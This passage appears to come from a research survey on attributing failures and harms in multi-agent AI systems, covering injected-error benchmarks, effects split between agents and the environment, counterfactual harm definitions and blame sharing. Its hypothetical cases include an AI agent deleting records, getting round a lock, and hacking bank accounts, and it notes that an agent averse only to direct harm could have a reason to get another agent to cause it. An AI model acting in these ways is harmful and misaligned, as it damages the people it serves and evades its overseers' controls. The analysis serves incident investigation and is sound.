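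| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Small differences between these numbers mean little. For example, Opus 4.8's 39.3% matches 11 correct answers out of 28, so a different result on one run would change it by about 3.6 percentage points.

The labels in Who&When Pro have a better causal basis than annotations made after the fact. Who&When Pro replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue. It keeps the run only if it now fails (*ReCast*, 2026). This does not prove that the injected error caused the failure. If the agent would have succeeded only 80% of the time from that point without the error, a fifth of runs with harmless injections would also fail and stay in the benchmark, unless they were checked with repeated reruns.

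The injections can also leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier to score each step from that step's words alone. In the two agent systems whose logs include the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the reasoning stopped right after the injected error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time.

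GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors in that system. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels found at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added task-related reasoning after the error. In another benchmark, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors. High scores on injected errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method finds the errors behind a real failure.

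Some of the older results are also easy to match. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a rule that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, the rule found the right step 17.2% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, describing attribution on them as nearly saturated.

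Judges do better when they can see what each agent saw. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that full traces improved accuracy by up to 76.5% over partial ones. But even a perfect judge would only name a step whose correction reverses the outcome, without measuring how much of that step's effect came through another agent.

### Separating other agents from tools

CAR measures a total effect, as does CausalFlow when it reruns a programming task. The injections in Who&When Pro also test a total effect, since all later steps can respond to the error. CHIEF only uses a model to judge whether a correction would have reversed the outcome. None of these methods separates the part of an effect that passes through other agents from the part that passes through tools and the environment.

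The closest work is *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (September 2026). It defines the direct effect of a step the same way as a state-specific effect, with all later actions kept as recorded. The mediated effect is the rest of the total effect, measured with shared random numbers. In a constructed chain of steps with a total effect of 0.5, the method correctly attributed 0.25 to the later steps.

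If the later actions are agents' decisions and the tools generate new responses, this is the split that counts the state first. But the definition holds all agents' later actions fixed together, so the mediated effect combines other agents' responses with the same agent's later decisions.

Other experiments isolate the effect of a single message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (November 2026) records one agent's message and then gives a second agent the original, nothing, or a neutral placebo of the same format. The task, model, tools and permissions stay the same, and the second agent takes one action. Any average difference between these conditions must come through the second agent's response, because the message can't affect the environment in any other way. The tasks are synthetic, and because each has only one action, no third agent can react and no tool can pass the effect on to a later step.

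*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that exchange internal model data instead of text. It distinguishes the value of a message's content from the value of having a separate agent send it, and finds that similar overall effects can have opposing components.

Agents can also affect each other through what they leave in the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix several bugs in the same software. The success rate per bug was 58.9% when the researchers restored a correct version of the code before each task, and 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier work. The difference measures the effect of inherited code, but it doesn't separate failures the code causes directly from those it causes by leading the next agent to make a bad decision.

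*Verifying the Verifiers* presents a system that classifies failures as the agent's fault or as the result of a defective task or environment. Its best version ran code and tests in an isolated environment and agreed closely with human annotators. But this classification doesn't identify the path by which a failure affected the outcome, because an agent's mistake can act through a tool, and a broken tool can act by misleading an agent.

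We could use replay to separate a step's direct effect from its effect through the other agents' responses. We would combine the recorded and changed versions of the step with the other agents' recorded and changed responses, and rerun the tools in all four combinations. This is hardest when a response depends on something that exists in only one version of the run. If a second agent's recorded action edits a file that the first agent no longer creates, the edit fails, and the failure becomes part of the first agent's measured direct effect. We could rewrite the edit to fit, but then the second agent's action would no longer be fixed.

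## What the split shows about a harm another agent carried out

Suppose a second agent carried out a harm, and an investigator has divided the effect of a first agent's action on that harm into the agents' part and the environment's part. The first agent may have given an instruction, handed over a faulty tool, or failed to step in, but these three kinds of contribution do not correspond to the two parts.

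### Instructing, sabotaging and standing by

In a hypothetical case, a company loses its customer records because a second agent deletes them. The outcome is 1 if the records are lost and 0 otherwise. Each row of the table shows how the outcome would have changed if the first agent had behaved properly. The agents are counted first, as in the theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues.

| What the first agent did | What the second agent would otherwise have done | Total effect | Agents' part | Environment's part |
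|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told it to delete the records | Left them alone | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left a faulty clean-up script | Run a working script, harmlessly | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Labelled the live records a test copy | Left them alone | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Didn't lock the records | Tried to delete them and failed | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Didn't lock the records | Seen the lock, then got round it (probability 0.9) or given up | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
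| Didn't lock the records | Tried, failed, then got round the lock (probability 0.9) or given up | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

As in the gridworld, the whole effect of an instruction is counted in the agents' part, and the Shapley value would assign all of it to the second agent. The numbers would be the same if the first agent had threatened the second, lied to it, or innocently passed on somebody else's message. They would also be the same if the first agent had asked only for more disk space and the second had chosen to delete the records to get it.

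The split is reversed in the faulty script case because the second agent runs the script either way. That agent's share is zero even if it skipped a test that would have caught the bug. To see whether skipping the test mattered, we have to compute a separate total effect for the decision to run the script untested. That effect is also −1, and since there was only one loss, the two total effects can't be shares of the harm.

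A false label also changes the state of the system, but its effect splits the same way as an instruction's because it works by misleading the second agent. An investigator who assumed that the environment's part covered all damage done through files and tools would miss the harm done by a false label.

If a lock would have worked, the loss counts toward the environment's part, even though the second agent deleted the records on purpose. That agent would have tried to delete them with or without the lock, so its behaviour doesn't change. In the last two rows, the split depends on whether the second agent would have noticed the lock before trying, which has little to do with how bad it was to leave the records unlocked. Counting the state first is more informative here, as it was for the backup approver, because it gives −1 for the lock and +0.9 for the second agent's response in both rows.

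*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in multi-agent AI systems, makes a similar comparison. Investigators remove an agent or event from a replay and measure how much less likely the harm becomes, once with the other agents free to compensate and once with chosen events held at their recorded values. This works when the suspected cause is an instruction or a faulty script. But an agent that merely failed to lock the records would score zero both times, because removing it changes nothing. Measuring the effect of an omission requires adding the missing action to the replay.

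Some definitions of responsibility require more than that an agent's action affected the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold an agent responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In one of their examples, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and then a governor both support the petition. If the board refuses, neither is responsible under this definition, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor could not overrule the board. Yet if the governor would have agreed with probability 0.8, the board's refusal cut the prisoner's chance of clemency from 0.8 to zero.

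### How people judge an agent that acts through another

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people judge harm done on another's instructions. Participants read about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI chooses to hack. In the last, the AI chooses both the goal and the means. About 50 people rated each version on scales from 0 to 100.

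| Who chose what | Causal role: user | Causal role: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 82 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

If the AI would not have hacked anything without a request, the first two versions have the same total effect and the same split, but participants blamed the user 37 points less in the second. Part of this drop may reflect different beliefs about what would have happened without the user, since participants in the second version rated the likelihood of the losses in that case at 41 out of 100. But who chose the harmful means also seems to matter, and the split doesn't include that.

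A measure does not have to match these judgments. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI even when both performed the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story led participants to judge the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Neither change would by itself alter the effect of the user's instruction.

Other experiments suggest what else an investigator would need to know. In three experiments, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (*Responsibility for influencing others*, 2026) found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still if the influencers knew their potential impact. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024), participants' judgments of simulated semi-autonomous driving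 cases depended on how unexpected an agent's action was, what would have happened otherwise, and how much the agent actually contributed. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, also consider what an action reveals about the agent's intentions.

The results on agents who could not have made much difference are mixed. The model in *If not me, then who?* (2024) predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, which would favour the total effect as a measure. But Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome.

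### Counterfactual harm

An effect becomes a harm only when we say who is worse off and compared with what. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the action an agent took, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$. If $x$ is the context, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the affected person's utility, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\} \,\big|\, a,x,y\big].$$

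Swapping the two utilities in the formula for harm gives the formula for benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the two actions, but the maximum in each formula keeps gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The second kills such patients in 10% of cases, assuming that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Its harm is therefore 0.1 and its benefit 0.4, compared with 0 and 0.3 for the first treatment.

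When a run ends in the worst possible outcome, no alternative can be worse, so the harm equals the total counterfactual effect. If we take vasopressors as the default in the sepsis run, the harm of choosing ventilation at step 10 is 0.82.

The choice of default matters most for failures to act. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, because nobody expects her to give them away. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, leaving the records unlocked is a harm if locking them was the first agent's job. If the first agent were a bystander with no such duty, the harm would be zero, even though the total effect of locking them could be the same −1.

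Richens and colleagues also define path-specific harm, which excludes effects along chosen causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. The total harm is zero because Bob would have lost them anyway, but the direct harm is 1 if we hold Eve's action fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing.

Richens and colleagues then describe two stories with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him to spare him that. In both stories, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. They use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to affect what Eve would do. Which measure applies therefore depends on Alice's reason for acting, which can't be determined from the causal model.

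### Harm as actual causation

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it is an actual cause of their getting an outcome below that level rather than a better one. The paper uses Halpern's pinning test to identify actual causes. Under this test, Alice harms Bob by stealing his clubs whatever Eve would have done, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a path.

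They add a stricter category, strict harm, which excludes cases in which the alternative would have been even worse. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because a collision would have injured him more severely. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him, so the dispute is partly about how another agent, Bob, would have responded.

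Beckers and colleagues object that the path-based approach gives the modeller too much freedom, since it offers no principle for choosing paths. Richens and colleagues reply that paths and defaults are part of the question, just as a drug trial must specify what it compares the drug with. They also argue that the rival definition, which allows free pinning, finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. If we pin the second sharpshooter's inaction but let the first one respond to the attempt, the rescue succeeds, so under the rival definition the officer harmed the soldier.

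The total effect of a rescue attempt is zero here, and so are the agents' part and the environment's part, whichever we count first. The supposed harm appears only if we hold one enemy's actions fixed and let the other respond. I see no reason to use that combination when investigating what the officer could have achieved.

The split helps when one agent repairs another's damage. Suppose Alice steals $100 from Bob and Eve, out of pity, gives him $100. Without the theft there would have been no gift, so the total effect on Bob's money is zero. Not stealing would change Bob's money by +$100 through the environment and −$100 through the agents, whichever we count first. The split therefore shows both the theft and the gift, while a default utility equal to what Bob started with would imply that nobody harmed him.

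### Harm through chosen agents

In their 2024 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas into "agent-specific counterfactual harm", which would measure the harm an action causes through a set of agents. They mention it in one clause and don't define it. Their 2025 paper doesn't develop it, and nobody else appears to have published a definition or a measurement.

Agent-specific harm could be defined by keeping the recorded action but having the chosen agents act as they would have after the default action. The harm is then the affected person's average gain in utility, with losses counted as zero. For the patient who died after two rounds of C, with E as the default, the clinician-specific harm would be 0.429, the same as the clinician-specific effect. The two differ when the agents' responses could also have left the person worse off. If the responses would have raised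 the person's utility by 10 in half of the cases and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the effect would be zero but the harm would be 5.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) is the closest existing work, and it concerns a single human who uses an AI aid. It models the predictions experts make with the aid and compares them with the predictions they would have made alone. It then uses observational data to bound the average harm and looks for system settings that keep that harm below a chosen limit. All the harm passes through the expert, so none of it has to be attributed to other agents or to later changes in the environment.

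Computing agent-specific harm also requires an assumption about noise other than noise monotonicity. Under noise monotonicity, a treatment with an 80% survival rate never kills any of the 50% of patients who would survive untreated. The harm of the allergenic treatment would therefore be 0 instead of 0.1, although survival rates alone allow anything from 0 to 0.2. The assumption would remove the harm that Richens and colleagues set out to measure. They suggest using an upper bound on harm when the mechanism is unknown, which would be safer.

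They also suggest that we might want AI agents to be strongly averse to direct harm but less averse to harm that passes through other agents. This could keep an agent from interfering with everyone whose behaviour it affects. But it would also give the agent a reason to get someone else to cause the harm.

### A clinician with 73.5% of the blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2025) move from effects to blame when they discuss the sepsis run. The clinician could perhaps have predicted how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how the AI would respond, especially if the clinician had never worked with the current version of the model. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

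The environment accounts for 54.4% of the total effect, and the environment and the clinician's own later responses together account for 73.5%. Subtracting gives 19.1% for the clinician's responses and 26.5% for the AI, though the paper doesn't state these two figures.

This calculation treats a share of an effect as a degree of fault. The clinician's share would be 73.5% whether the total effect was 0.82 or 0.02, as long as the proportions stayed the same. The effect also depends on hindsight, because we infer the noise from a run that we know ended in failure. A drug that saves 90% of patients is a better choice than one that saves 80%. But if patients' responses to the two drugs are independent, the second would have saved 80% of those whom the first failed to save. A clinician who chose the first drug for one of those patients would then be responsible for an effect of 0.8 without being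 at fault.

Subtracting the AI's share doesn't remove everything the clinician couldn't foresee. The environment's part compares two worlds in which the AI has already changed its recommendations. The clinician's 19.1% includes reactions to those recommendations, and a clinician who can't predict what the AI will recommend can't fully predict their own reactions.

The clinician's 73.5% share of the blame also depends on counting the agents first. If counting the state first raised the agents' part to 0.72, as it could in this run, the clinician's share would fall to 49%, given the same division between the AI and the clinician.

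Whether the clinician could have foreseen the AI's responses is a separate factual question. An investigator could ask how long the clinician had worked with this version, what their training covered, and how well similar clinicians predict its recommendations, though the answer is unlikely to be a simple yes or no. For AI agents, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm using the agent's internal model, which is closer to what the agent could foresee than an effect computed from the true model. Reduced responsibility for ignorance must not extend to people who should have known better, or clinicians would have a reason not to learn how their AI behaves.

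If the clinician had known how the AI would respond and had chosen ventilation for that reason, intending the patient to die, the effects and their shares would be the same. The AI's 26.5% share would then be evidence of the clinician's plan, and most people would blame this clinician more than one who made an honest mistake. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that people hold influencers more responsible when they act knowingly. The proposal can restore the clinician's blame to 100% once the AI's responses are foreseeable, but it doesn't distinguish foreseeing a response from exploiting it.

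Triantafyllou and colleagues could fairly reply that they offer the split as an input to judgment. They propose adding it to existing methods of assigning blame, which first identify the critical actions and then assess what each agent could have predicted. The 73.5% applies only after someone has found the AI's responses unforeseeable. Mu and Najib similarly say that their shares of responsibility do not formalise moral responsibility. *HANSARD* separately reports how many agents' inaction investigators had to pin, and does not treat that number as a degree of responsibility.

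An investigator can use the split to decide what to look into. The AI's responses carried 26.5% of the effect, so it is worth finding out what the clinician knew about the AI. That would hardly matter if they had carried 1%. The investigator should then estimate how much better vasopressors would have looked at step 10, given what a competent clinician could have known about the patient and the AI at the time. That estimate could be far from 73.5% of 0.82 and could even favour ventilation.
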